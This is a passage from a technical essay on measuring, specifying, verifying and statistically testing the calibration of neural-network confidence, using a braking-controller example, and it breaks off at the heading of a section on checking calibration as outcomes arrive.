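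Ordinary networks are likely to give almost every image its own confidence value. Each group then contains a single image, and a zero ECE would require the exact true rate for each one. Strict calibration would then mean being right about every individual case, which is far more than the definition was intended to require.

In practice, people sort the $N$ test predictions into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence and compare averages within each bin:

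$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{1}{N}\,\Big|\sum_{i \in B_m} \big(y_i - p(x_i)\big)\Big|$$

Whether the binned error reflects the jump depends on where the bin edges fall. With the 15 equal-width bins that Vasilev and D'yakonov use, an edge at 0.6 separates 0.599 from 0.601, and the binned error with plenty of data is 0.299. With 16 bins, both outputs share a bin and the error is 0. The choice of bins also affects results for real networks. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, compared versions of a small image classifier using 5 bins and then 2,000, and found that the relation between calibration error and predictive quality reversed.

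### Distance from calibration

Błasiok and colleagues propose to measure the distance to the nearest perfectly calibrated predictor, whichever one that is:

$$\mathrm{dCE}(p) = \min_{q\ \text{calibrated}} \mathbb{E}\,|p(x) - q(x)|$$

Each way of dividing the inputs into groups gives one calibrated predictor, which assigns every group its true frequency. Two inputs can be divided in only two ways, so the calibrated predictors in the original city are (0.6, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.3). The network that outputs 0.601 and 0.599 is at distance 0.001 from the first. A network that outputs 0.75 and 0.45, the average of the two calibrated predictors, is at distance 0.15 from both, so averaging two calibrated networks can produce a miscalibrated one.

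If the outputs move by 0.001 on average, this distance changes by at most 0.001, so it never jumps. It is hard to compute directly because even ten inputs can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways. It also depends on the inputs themselves, while most test records keep only the confidences and outcomes. Błasiok and colleagues construct two situations in which those records look identical but the distances differ. In one instance of their construction, the network in both situations outputs 0.4 and 0.6 equally often, and the true frequencies are 0.6 and 0.4 respectively. The distance is 0.1 in one situation and at most 0.04 in the other.

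Smooth calibration error needs only the confidences and outcomes:

$$\mathrm{smCE}(p) = \sup_{w}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big[\,w(p(x))\,(y - p(x))\,\big]$$

Here $w$ gives each confidence value a weight between −1 and 1, and the weights of two confidences can differ by no more than the confidences do. Without this restriction on differences, the formula would give the ECE. For outputs of 0.601 and 0.599, the unrestricted choice is a weight of 1 for the first and −1 for the second, which yields 0.299. With the restriction, the two weights can differ by at most 0.002, and the error is about 0.0003. When the network in the second city outputs 0.6 for everything, a constant weight of 1 yields the full 0.18.

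Smooth calibration error is at most twice the distance from calibration. The distance can be much larger than the smooth error, up to a constant times the square root of that error. The pair of identical records shows why no measure based on such records could track the distance closely.

Adding the width of the widest bin turns the binned error into an upper bound on the distance from calibration. With 16 bins, the outputs 0.601 and 0.599 have a valid but loose bound of 0.0625.

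A small distance from calibration can still lead to bad decisions. Suppose the outputs move the other way, to 0.599 for $a$ and 0.601 for $b$. The controller now brakes lightly for the likely obstacle and hard for the unlikely one, and its average loss rises from 2.4 to 3.9. The distance from calibration is still 0.001, but the ECE is 0.301, which reflects the danger. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) describe this as a trade-off: the ECE protects decisions but in many cases can't be estimated from data, while the distance can be tested but doesn't protect decisions.

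The controller can regain part of the protection by adding a little noise to the confidence before applying its threshold. It then treats 0.599 and 0.601 almost alike, and the loss falls back to about 2.4. For controllers of this kind, a small smooth error limits the avoidable loss, but the limit shrinks only with the square root of the error. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) reports that this square-root dependence is unavoidable. An engineer writing a calibration requirement therefore has to know how the controller uses the confidence before choosing a measure.

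### No finite counterexample

Any violation of a k-safety property can be shown with at most $k$ traces, as with the two applications that break the bank's income rule. No number of traces is enough to show a violation of calibration, under three premises about what a system is and what an observer sees.

The system must include the input distribution. Athavale and colleagues point out that the input alone determines each trace of a deterministic network, so the network has the same set of traces in both cities. Adding the true outcome to each trace doesn't distinguish the cities, because both have the same four traces ($a$ and $b$, each with and without an obstacle) and a set doesn't record how often each trace occurs. Calibration is therefore not a hyperproperty of the network alone. Let the system be the network together with an input distribution, and let a trace be one frame drawn from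 that distribution, with its confidence and true outcome.

The observer must see outcomes, not probabilities. Clarkson and Schneider show that states can also record probabilities, and that details of the model can then change how a property is classified. One of their security properties is a safety hyperproperty when the system has finitely many states, but may not be when it has infinitely many. If every trace in the second city recorded its own probability, adding the probabilities of the four traces would prove miscalibration, but frames from a real camera don't record their probabilities.

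The confidences must lie strictly between 0 and 1. A network that outputs exactly 1 when there is no obstacle violates calibration in a single trace, at least if that frame has a positive probability of occurring. Rounding alone can produce such an output, because in 32-bit arithmetic the confidence becomes exactly 1 once one score exceeds the other by about 17.

For any finite list of frames and outcomes, there is a distribution in which the listed frames are equally likely and each contains an obstacle with probability equal to the network's confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated under this distribution. The distribution can also produce the list, because each confidence lies strictly between 0 and 1 and so either outcome is possible every time a frame is drawn. Since this works for a list of any length, calibration is not $k$-safety for any $k$.

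The construction lets the same frame occur both with and without an obstacle. If each frame fully determines whether an obstacle is present, the distribution can instead include other frames with the same confidence and the opposite outcome, if they exist, until the frequency of obstacles matches that confidence.

Relaxing the requirement doesn't make it refutable. A perfectly calibrated system also has an ECE and a distance from calibration below 0.05, so the same construction rules out a finite counterexample to either bound. Suppose a network reports an obstacle with confidence 0.9 in twenty independent frames and all are empty. A calibrated network would produce that result with probability $10^{-20}$. This is a strong reason not to trust the network, but it is statistical evidence, not proof of miscalibration.

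When confidences stay strictly between 0 and 1, calibration is a liveness hyperproperty in Clarkson and Schneider's sense. This means that any finite set of observations could have come from a calibrated system. Their example of a service agreement on mean response time is also a liveness hyperproperty.

They also prove that a system that satisfies a safety hyperproperty still does so after some of its traces are removed. Calibration lacks this guarantee too. A proof that a network is robust in all weather conditions also covers fog, but a network that is calibrated over all weather conditions combined may be badly wrong in fog, just as the output of 0.6 is wrong by 0.3 for a car that meets only frame $b$.

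### A fixed set of labelled frames

An engineer could object that the unknown distribution is unnecessary. With a fixed set of 10,000 labelled frames, the binned error can be calculated directly from the 10,000 outputs. Requiring this error to stay below 0.05 on those frames is a k-safety property with $k = 10{,}000$, because the traces for the whole set demonstrate any violation.

The objection is correct, but the arithmetic is still useful. Emde and colleagues define certified calibration error as the largest binned error that an attacker could cause on a given dataset by changing each image by up to a stated distance. They start from proven limits on how far each confidence can move, then search for the worst combination of confidences and bins. This is an optimisation problem with continuous and binary variables, which they solve approximately. The result covers both stability and calibration,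 and does not refer to a distribution.

But the dataset version covers only the frames in the dataset. If the 10,000 frames come from the first city, the network that always outputs 0.6 passes even though it is off by 0.18 in the second city. A network could also pass by outputting the dataset's base rate for every frame.

A good network can also have a high measured ECE. Lu and colleagues consider $n$ samples whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a predictor that outputs every rate exactly. If each distinct output forms its own group, every group holds one sample, whose outcome is 0 or 1. The measured ECE then averages about 0.33, however large $n$ is. A predictor that always outputs 0.5 would score about 0.003 on 10,000 such samples. Grouping outputs into bins reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. Lu and colleagues remove it by squaring each bin's total error, which makes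 the true rates the best outputs on average. The score still describes only the samples in the dataset.

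## Specifying and proving claims about calibration

Calibration depends on how often each kind of input occurs, so a formal claim about it has to specify the source of those frequencies. The source can be a fixed dataset, a distribution that is assumed or fitted to data, or a set of distributions. A proof of the claim holds only for that source.

### A logic whose worlds are datasets

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) uses statistical epistemic logic, a modal logic, meaning that every formula is evaluated at a "possible world". Each world is a possible test dataset whose records hold an input, its true label and the classifier's label.

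A static formula describes one record. For the braking network, let $\psi(x)$ mean that the network reports an obstacle in frame $x$, and $h(x)$ that an obstacle is there. Further operators turn such formulas into statements about the dataset $w$:

| Formula | Meaning in the dataset $w$ |
|---|---|
| $\mathbb{P}_I\,\psi$ | The share of records that satisfy $\psi$ lies in the interval $I$ |
| $\psi \supset \varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds in the part of $w$ that satisfies $\psi$ |
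| $\Delta_T\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds after the transformation $T$, such as data cleaning |
| $\psi_0 \sim \psi_1$ | A chosen variable has nearly the same distribution in two parts of $w$ |
| $\mathsf{K}\,\varphi$ | $\varphi$ holds in every dataset close to $w$ |

Kawamoto's running example is a pedestrian detector. The formula $h(x) \supset \mathbb{P}_{0.95}\,\psi(x)$ means that the detector finds 95% of the pedestrians. Adding the prefix $\mathit{sunny}(x) \supset$ restricts the claim to photographs from sunny days, and a second formula can express a recall of 80% in snow.

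The logic uses the operator $\sim$ to express fairness. *Towards Logical Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the logic, needed a less direct "counterfactual" operator. One of the fairness notions, sufficiency, comes close to calibration. It requires that, among inputs with the same predicted label, the true labels have the same distribution in two groups of people. But it only compares the groups and ignores the confidence. A detector whose alarms are right half the time for both men and women passes, even if it gives them all a confidence of 0.99.

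Kawamoto gives no formula for calibration, but the operators are enough for one. Let $c_v(x)$ mean that the network gives frame $x$ the confidence $v$. Calibration to within 0.05 is then

$$\bigwedge_{v}\Big(\mathbb{P}_0\,c_v(x)\;\vee\;\big(c_v(x)\supset \mathbb{P}_{[v-0.05,\;v+0.05]}\,h(x)\big)\Big)$$

with each interval cut off at 0 and 1. The conjunction runs over finitely many values, because the logic assumes a finite set of data. The first alternative covers confidences that no record has, since $\supset$ is false when the part it selects is empty.

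A network outputs 0.6 as the probability of an obstacle in every frame. In a dataset of 100 frames from the first city, 45 of the 50 clear silhouettes and 15 of the 50 dim smudges have an obstacle. That is 60% of the frames, which matches the output, so the formula holds. In the second city, 80 silhouettes and 20 smudges contain 78 obstacles, so the formula fails. Its truth depends on the dataset, so it can differ between the cities even though the network is the same.

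This formula limits the gap at each confidence value separately. ECE averages the gaps, which the grammar cannot express because none of its operators adds probabilities. Kawamoto handles the same problem for expected loss by adding a symbol whose meaning is defined outside the grammar, and ECE would need one too. Since most images have a unique confidence value, the engineer also has to replace the single values $v$ with bins.

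The logic makes a claim exact but adds no evidence for it. Checking a formula without $\mathsf{K}$ on a finite dataset takes time proportional to the number of records. A dataset can also be infinite and represent the true distribution, but then the check is impossible in general, and a finite sample must be used instead.

The operator $\mathsf{K}$ expresses stability. Kawamoto counts two datasets as close if their inputs can be matched so that none moves by more than $\epsilon$. Robustness is $\mathsf{K}$ followed by the formula for recall, and Kawamoto notes that $\mathsf{K}$ can also precede any other performance measure. $\mathsf{K}$ followed by the calibration formula means that the network stays calibrated on this dataset however someone perturbs the frames by up to $\epsilon$. There are far too many perturbed datasets to enumerate, and Kawamoto leaves algorithms to future work.

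### The worst case over a fixed dataset

Emde and colleagues, whose certified calibration error came up earlier, compute such worst cases for one dataset. They need a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on each confidence, and a certificate that the predicted label does not change within the stated distance.

The worst-case Brier score can be computed exactly. Let $c_n$ be 1 if prediction $n$ is correct and 0 if not, and let $z_n$ be its confidence. The score is the average of $(c_n - z_n)^2$. An attacker who cannot change the label maximises each term by lowering the confidence of a correct prediction to its lower bound $l_n$ or raising that of a wrong one to its upper bound $u_n$. Each term depends on only one input, so these choices also maximise the average.

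| Prediction | Certified limit | Largest squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Confidence at least 0.7 | 0.09 |
| Wrong | Confidence at most 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Correct | Confidence at least 0.5 | 0.25 |

The worst possible Brier score for these three is 0.70/3, or about 0.233.

ECE is harder because predictions in the same bin interact. If the three predictions share a bin, their gaps of 0.3, −0.6 and 0.5 partly cancel, and the binned error is 0.2/3, about 0.07. Lowering the wrong prediction's confidence from 0.6 to 0.5 improves the Brier score but raises the binned error to 0.1. An attacker trying to raise ECE wants the gaps within a bin to have the same sign, and can also push a prediction across a bin edge.

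Emde and colleagues write this as a mixed-integer program. Each prediction gets a yes-or-no variable and a separate confidence for every bin, and the program maximises the sum of the bins' total gaps. Their solver takes under two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins, and it found errors up to about 0.2 higher than gradient ascent did. But it returns the worst combination it finds, and a worse one may exist. They call the result an *approximate* certified calibration error, and it cannot be used to prove that the error stays below some limit.

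The easy half of their work gives a sound but loose bound on the binned error. This error never exceeds the average absolute gap, which never exceeds the square root of the Brier score. In the example, the average gap is at most 1.4/3, about 0.47, and the square root of the Brier score, 0.233, is about 0.48.

The certificates come from randomised smoothing, so they hold for the smoothed classifier and each has a small chance of being wrong. At the usual error rate of 0.1% per image, a test of 500 images has at most 0.5 wrong certificates on average. One wrong certificate can shift the average by at most 1/500, which is tolerable, but the "exact" bound is exact only given the limits it takes as input. Emde and colleagues also leave out images whose label they cannot certify at the distance in question, and an attacker would presumably try those first.

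An attack that raised a classifier's ECE from 3.70% to 47.23% without changing its predictions did so by lowering the confidence in the true label. The opposite attack, at the same strength, reduced the ECE to 1.06% because it used the labels to correct the network's mistakes in confidence. Training against ordinary adversarial images limited the damage but raised the ECE before an attack to 9.03%, and attacks then raised it to as much as 13.54%.

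They also trained networks directly against calibration attacks. On CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean distance of 1.0, the approximate certified error fell from 56.36% to 47.08% among models with nearly the best certified accuracy. At a distance of 0.05, it fell only from 10.90% to 9.97%, and on ImageNet the training made little difference.

### The same bound as a network query

Over a fixed labelled set, the Brier bound also fits into a VNN-LIB 2.0 query, with one copy of the network per frame. Let $p(x)$ be the braking network's confidence that there is an obstacle, and take three frames $\bar{x}_1, \bar{x}_2, \bar{x}_3$, of which the first and third contain one. The query looks for perturbed frames that push the score above 0.25:

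$$\exists x_1,x_2,x_3:\; \bigwedge_i \|x_i-\bar{x}_i\|\le\epsilon \;\wedge\; (1-p(x_1))^2+p(x_2)^2+(1-p(x_3))^2>0.75$$

The declaration `equal-to` makes the second and third copies equal to the first. The true labels are constants, which leaves the predicted labels free to change. If the solver proves that no counterexample frames exist, the score stays at 0.25 or below.

The limits of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 from the table would answer this query, since they keep the score at or below 0.233. An engineer can prove each limit with an ordinary single-copy query and calculate the rest, which avoids both the squares and a query with 10,000 copies of the network. The single-copy queries don't need to convert scores to confidences either, because the logarithm rule used earlier for pruned networks turns a confidence of at least 0.7 into a margin of at least about 0.85, which is a linear condition.

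ECE has no such shortcut. VNN-LIB can describe which bin each confidence falls into, but each assignment of frames to bins gives a different sum to bound. With 15 bins, three frames have 3,375 possible assignments, and a query that lists them all grows 15-fold with each additional frame.

### A stated input distribution

To get beyond a dataset, one can give the verifier a probability distribution over inputs. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, consider claims of the form

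$$f(p_1,\dots,p_v)\ge 0,\qquad p_i=\Pr[\,g_i(x,\mathrm{net}(x))\ge 0\,]$$

The functions $g_i$ describe events, such as "the network approves this applicant", and $f$ combines their probabilities. A typical fairness claim requires the approval rate of a disadvantaged group to be at least 0.8 times that of an advantaged one.

Their algorithm reuses the bounding and splitting of ordinary verifiers. It cuts the input space into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. If the bounds prove that the event happens throughout a box, the algorithm adds the box's probability to the lower bound on $p_i$. If they prove that it happens nowhere in the box, the algorithm subtracts that probability from the upper bound. It splits the undecided boxes again, starting with the most probable.

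Take the small network used earlier to explain bounds, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)+0.1$, with $x$ uniform between −1 and 1, and ask how likely the output is to reach 0.3:

| Range of x | Output | Reaches 0.3? | Bounds on the probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.1 | Never | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | Always | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.35 to 0.6 | Always | 0.375 to 0.5 |
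| 0 to 0.125 | 0.1 to 0.225 | Never | 0.375 to 0.4375 |

Only the range from 0.125 to 0.25 is still undecided. The true probability is 0.4, but the bounds in the third row were already enough to prove a requirement of at least 0.35. These bounds are certain, unlike an estimate from samples. Boetius and colleagues also prove that, with suitable splitting rules, the algorithm eventually decides every claim except those exactly on a threshold.

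This can take a long time because the problem is #P-hard, which makes it at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, whereas ordinary verification has to find only one. For one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network under uniformly distributed inputs, the method bounded the violation rate between 0.17% and 2.92% after ten seconds, and between 1.12% and 1.75% after an hour. An exact method took almost nine hours to compute the rate as 1.43%. On a set of small fairness problems, the median time was 4 seconds, compared with 44 seconds for the older tool FairSquare.

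The number of inputs is the main limit. On census data, the algorithm verified a fairness claim in under 30 minutes for each network with up to seven input variables, but ran for more than an hour with eight. Widening a four-input network to 10,000 neurons hardly affected the time, although the larger networks were no more accurate and may have learned equally simple boundaries. A camera image has far too many inputs for this kind of splitting.

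Boetius and colleagues verify fairness, safety and robustness rather than calibration, but their form has room for it. Add the true label $y$ as one more input, which the network ignores. For confidences between 0.8 and 0.9, let $p_1$ be the probability that the confidence lies in this bin and $y=1$, and $p_2$ the probability that it lies in the bin at all. The requirement

$$0.75 \le \frac{p_1}{p_2} \le 0.95$$

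is then a binned version of calibration with a tolerance of 0.05, and it covers every input the distribution can produce.

The distribution must now give the probability of each label for each input, which is what the network was trained to estimate. If the engineer fits the distribution to the same census records, the proof shows that one fitted model agrees with another. This can still reveal that the network disagrees with a trusted statistical model on some rare kind of input, but it is a weaker result than showing that the network's probabilities match the real population.

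### Every distribution in a set

An engineer who doubts any single distribution can require the property for all the distributions in a set $\mathcal{P}_0$. Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, write such a specification as

$$\forall p_0\in\mathcal{P}_0:\quad \psi(\phi(p_0))\le 0$$

Here $\phi(p_0)$ is the distribution of the network's outputs when its inputs follow $p_0$, and $\psi$ turns that distribution into a number. The network may also be random, as when its weights are drawn from a distribution. One use is for images unlike anything in the training data, where the expected confidence in each label must stay below a threshold for every noise distribution in the set.

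Their proof method attaches a penalty function to each layer. Any choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound on $\psi$, and an optimiser searches for the choice that gives the lowest bound. For example, suppose a single neuron's input $X$ lies between −1 and 1 and has mean 0, and we want to bound the average of its output, $\mathrm{ReLU}(X)$. Ignoring the mean gives a bound of 1. But because the mean is 0, subtracting $0.5X$ leaves the average unchanged, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-0.5x$ never exceeds 0.5. This bound of 0.5 is the best possible, since a variable that is −1 or 1 with equal probability attains it.

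Using more knowledge of the noise requires richer penalties. In one experiment, Berrada and colleagues assumed noise of at most 0.04 per pixel, with tails no heavier than those of a given bell curve. They measured how well the network's confidence separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. The guaranteed score was 5.4% using only the noise limits, 5.6% with penalties that use only the mean, and 23.2% with penalties that use the tails. This is a large improvement in the method, but it is of little use to anyone relying on the detector, because a detector with a guarantee below 50% could still be worse than guessing. For a small network with 256 neurons and adversarial changes of at most 0.01, however, the guarantee reached 65.0%.

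Among their further examples is one that they describe as ensuring "reliable uncertainty calibration". It requires the network to become less certain as noise grows. If $n_1$ has at least as much variance as $n_2$ in every pixel, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,H(\phi(x+n_1)) \ge \mathbb{E}\,H(\phi(x+n_2))$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities, which is largest when all labels are equally likely.

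This property neither implies nor follows from agreement between confidence and frequency. A network that is right half the time can satisfy the inequality by assigning confidence 0.99 on clean frames and 0.95 on noisy ones, even though it is badly miscalibrated. A calibrated two-label network may output exactly 0.5 for an ambiguous frame and have higher confidence for frames slightly to either side. Its entropy on the ambiguous frame is already at the maximum, so noise can only lower it, and the inequality fails. The requirement would rule out almost any useful classifier if it were applied at such frames.

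The general form can hold real calibration if the true label travels with the input to the output, so that $\psi$ sees confidence and outcome together. Smooth calibration error suits it best. For one fixed weight function $w$, the condition

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,w(p(x))\,(y-p(x))\,]-0.05\le 0$$

is a plain expected value, and for expected values Berrada and colleagues prove that the best penalties give an exact bound. Bounding the smooth error means proving this for every permitted $w$. The set $\mathcal{P}_0$ would also have to describe how obstacles go with images, and narrowly enough that some network can pass.

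### Probabilities in system requirements

System engineers rarely write in any of these notations. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) lets them write requirements in restricted English, with fixed places for the condition, the component, the timing and the response, and translates each sentence into temporal logic. An extension adds a place for a probability. An engineer could then require that when the detector's confidence exceeds 0.9, the car shall, with probability at least 0.99, start braking within two seconds. In a probabilistic temporal logic this becomes

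$$\mathbf{P}_{\ge 1}\,\big[\,\mathbf{G}\,(\mathrm{conf}>0.9 \Rightarrow \mathbf{P}_{\ge 0.99}[\,\mathbf{F}^{\le 2}\,\mathrm{braking}\,])\,\big]$$

where **F** means "at some moment" and the superscript is the deadline. A model checker can test the formula on a model of the car that gives the probability of each step from one state to the next.

Writing calibration this way can require more than intended. The inner $\mathbf{P}$ refers to the futures of one particular state, so the formula requires the stated probability in *every* state where the condition holds. Suppose the requirement is that whenever the confidence is 0.6, closer inspection at the next step finds an obstacle with probability 0.6. If the model has separate states for the silhouette and the smudge, with true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, a network that always outputs 0.6 fails in both. If the model merges them into one state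 labelled "confidence 0.6", and both are equally common, the network passes. Only the merged model expresses ordinary calibration, since the first requires the right probability for each kind of frame. The English sentence is the same for both models, so a reviewer has to read the model as well.

### Combining calibrated monitors

Calibrated confidence can also be used to estimate whether a proof about the whole system currently applies. A proof that a car with a learned controller is safe depends on assumptions, for instance that the sensor error stays below a limit ($A_1$) and that the road is no steeper than in the model ($A_2$). *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland et al., 2022) attaches a monitor to each assumption, and each monitor outputs a calibrated probability that its assumption currently holds. A logical formula, such as $A_1 \wedge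 A_2$, states when the safety proof applies, and a composition function combines the monitors' outputs into one confidence in that formula.

For two assumptions that must both hold, the natural function is the product. Suppose each monitor's output and its assumption are independent of the other monitor's. Let the outputs be $m_1$ and $m_2$, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the true frequencies at those outputs. The error of the product is

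$$|r_1r_2-m_1m_2|\;\le\;|r_1-m_1|+|r_2-m_2|$$

because all four numbers lie between 0 and 1. Averaged over cases, the ECE of the product is at most the sum of the two monitors' errors. Monitors with errors of 0.02 and 0.03 therefore give a combined confidence with an error of at most 0.05.

Independence is a strong premise, because low sun can upset the sensor and the road monitor at once. Suppose two calibrated monitors always output 0.9. The product is 0.81, but the probability that both assumptions hold can be anywhere from 0.8, if the assumptions never fail together, to 0.9, if they always do. The rule $m_1+m_2-1$ gives 0.8, which is a valid lower bound however the failures are related. Applied repeatedly to five such monitors, the rule gives only 0.5, while the product gives 0.59.

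Safety engineers often want confidence estimates to err on the low side, and Ruchkin and colleagues bound this conservatism as well as the calibration error. Some conservatism is inherent because the proof establishes that the car is safe if the assumptions hold, but the car may also be safe when they don't. A calibrated confidence in the assumptions can therefore understate the probability of safety but, as long as the proof is sound, cannot overstate it on average.

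The method was tested in two case studies, one with a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley and one with an underwater vehicle, both with neural controllers. The combined monitors were better calibrated than the individual ones and predicted safety violations. The bounds assume that each monitor's calibration error is known, but in practice it has to be estimated from recorded runs.

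## What data can establish about calibration

An engineer who wants to know how often obstacles are present when the braking network's confidence is near 0.9 can collect frames with confidences from 0.85 to 0.95, have people label them, and count. If the $n$ frames are independent draws from the input distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading count:

$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{observed frequency}-\text{true frequency}|>\varepsilon\,\big]\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

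For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, this gives $n = 738$, whatever the true frequency is. Getting independent samples is the hard part, because 738 consecutive frames at 30 frames per second cover about 25 seconds of road and perhaps one obstacle. The engineer therefore needs 738 separate encounters with obstacles.

### Why some binning is unavoidable

The count works because the engineer groups a range of confidences together. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) proved in *Distribution-free binary classification* that some such grouping is necessary without assumptions about the distribution.

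Their theorem concerns recalibration, which uses $n$ labelled cases to adjust the outputs of a finished network. Temperature scaling, a popular method, divides the network's scores by a fitted constant before converting them to confidences. Like several other common methods, it never maps two different confidences to the same new value. Let $h_n$ be the recalibrated network. A useful guarantee would be

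$$\Pr\Big[\,\big|\Pr[y=1\mid h_n(x)]-h_n(x)\big|\le\varepsilon_n\Big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

for every network and every distribution, with $\varepsilon_n$ shrinking to zero as $n$ grows. The theorem is that no method that keeps different confidences different can provide this.

Two imaginary cities show why. In the first, a coin toss for each frame decides whether there is an obstacle. In the second, a single coin toss for each confidence value decides whether all frames with that value have an obstacle or none do. If every frame has its own confidence value, samples from the two cities are indistinguishable. In the second city, the true frequency at a new value is 0 or 1, and the sample does not show which. An output less than 0.5 from one is more than 0.5 from the other, so it is less than 0.5 from the truth at most half the time. The formal proof uses confidence intervals and gives a weaker bound,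 $\varepsilon_n \ge (0.5-\alpha)/2$, which is 0.225 at 95% confidence, however much data there is.

The theorem doesn't strictly apply to computers, which can represent only finitely many numbers. But 32-bit arithmetic has about a billion values between 0 and 1, and each would need its own few hundred cases. The theorem also doesn't establish whether temperature scaling works well on ordinary data. It often does, but guaranteeing this requires assumptions about the data.

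### What histogram binning guarantees

Histogram binning sorts the labelled cases by confidence, cuts them into $B$ groups of nearly equal size, and replaces every confidence in a group's range with the group's observed frequency. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, proved that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every output of the new network is within

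$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor-1)}}$$

of the true frequency. (The proof assumes that confidences don't repeat, which a little random noise can ensure.) The ECE is then also at most $\varepsilon$. At 95% confidence, the formulas require these numbers of cases:

| Largest error | One fixed bin | Ten bins at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 185 | 3,010 |
| 0.05 | 738 | 12,000 |
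| 0.01 | 18,445 | 299,590 |

An earlier guarantee needed separate data for choosing the bins and for estimating their frequencies. Gupta and Ramdas avoid the split by showing that, once the cases at a bin's edges are known, the cases between them behave like fresh independent draws from that range. This reduced the number of cases needed from about 17,500 to about 1,500 for ten bins and an error of at most 0.1 on a new case with 90% probability. In a test on real credit-card default data, 500 cases were enough.

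The guarantee covers the binned network, not the original, and binning discards information. With a single bin, the output is always the base rate. Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 cases and 22 for 20,000. The braking controller has only three settings, so I doubt that limiting confidence to ten levels would be a serious loss.

### Bounding the error without bins

A team may still want to keep continuous confidences, for instance because training can't pass gradients through bins. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) gives two ways to bound the ECE of such a classifier from above. Both concern the calibration function $\eta(s)$, the true frequency of obstacles at confidence $s$.

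The first method assumes that $\eta$ has bounded variation, meaning that its total rise and fall between 0 and 1 is at most a known number $V$. If a higher confidence always means at least as high a chance of an obstacle, then $V = 1$. The method fits a step function to half of the data, measures its average distance from the confidences on the other half, and adds terms to allow for error in both steps. No finite sample can verify the assumption, though it is reasonable for a classifier that ranks frames sensibly.

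The second way avoids any such assumption by changing the classifier. It adds a small random disturbance, of typical size $h$, to each confidence. Each new confidence then mixes cases from many nearby original ones, which smooths $\eta$ and limits its slope to $1/(2h)$. Cases with similar new confidences can therefore be pooled to estimate $\eta$. With $h = 1/64$, the disturbance hardly affected how well classifiers for film reviews, spam and small photographs separated positive from negative cases.

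Bounding the error to within about 0.01 to 0.02 took roughly ten million samples. In tests on four artificial calibration functions, the ordinary binned ECE did very well on three but failed completely on the fourth, where more data didn't help. An engineer could not tell from the binned ECE alone which case applied.

### Testing and estimating

Deciding whether a network is calibrated can take less data than measuring how miscalibrated it is. *Testing Calibration in Nearly-Linear Time* (Hu, Jambulapati and colleagues, 2024) defines a calibration test as a procedure that, with probability at least 2/3, outputs "yes" if the network is perfectly calibrated and "no" if its distance from calibration is at least $\varepsilon$. If the distance is between zero and $\varepsilon$, either answer is allowed. Repeating the test enough times and taking the majority answer makes errors as rare as needed.

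The distance is measured here only as far as confidences and outcomes can determine it. A test needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples, and that many are enough, so making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes 100 times the data. For tests based on some common binned versions of the ECE, the requirement grows at least about as fast as $1/\varepsilon^{2.5}$, so the same reduction takes at least about 316 times the data.

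Real networks are never perfectly calibrated, so a more useful test accepts networks whose distance from perfect calibration is at most $\varepsilon_2$ and rejects those whose distance is at least $\varepsilon_1$. Smooth calibration error can be used for this test when $\varepsilon_1$ is at least four times $\varepsilon_2$, and a slower algorithm handles narrower gaps.

Measuring the full distance from calibration, which also depends on the inputs, is much harder. Qiao (2026) proved in *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* that computing it exactly is NP-hard, even for someone who knows the whole distribution. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find the exact distance in polynomial time in every case. Qiao also gives an algorithm that approximates the distance. For any fixed error, its running time is polynomial in the number of inputs, but the exponent grows as the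 error shrinks.

Estimating the distance to within $\varepsilon$ from samples alone can take at least on the order of $\sqrt{N}/\varepsilon$ samples, where $N$ is the number of possible inputs. A grey image of four by four pixels has $2^{128}$ possible values, whose square root is about $10^{19}$. This rules out an all-purpose estimator for camera images. However, with only about $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples, the distance computed on the sample is unlikely to exceed the true one by more than $\varepsilon$. A large measured distance is therefore evidence of miscalibration, but a small one may be an artefact of the sample.

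Full calibration over many labels is also infeasible to check, because the definition treats every list of probabilities as a separate group and there are too many lists. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that even distinguishing a perfectly calibrated network from one that is far from calibrated takes a number of samples exponential in the number of labels. For example, a network that always gives probability 0.1 to ten of its 20 labels has 184,756 possible outputs. One that always gives probability 0.05 to 20 of its 40 labels has about 138 billion. So nobody can check full calibration for a network with a thousand labels without further assumptions.

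Checking each label separately is easy, but the sum of two calibrated probabilities may be miscalibrated, which matters for a controller that brakes for "pedestrian or cyclist". Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum propose an intermediate requirement that the summed probability be smoothly calibrated for every set of labels. For a fixed tolerance, this can be checked in time polynomial in the number of labels.

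### Checking as outcomes arrive

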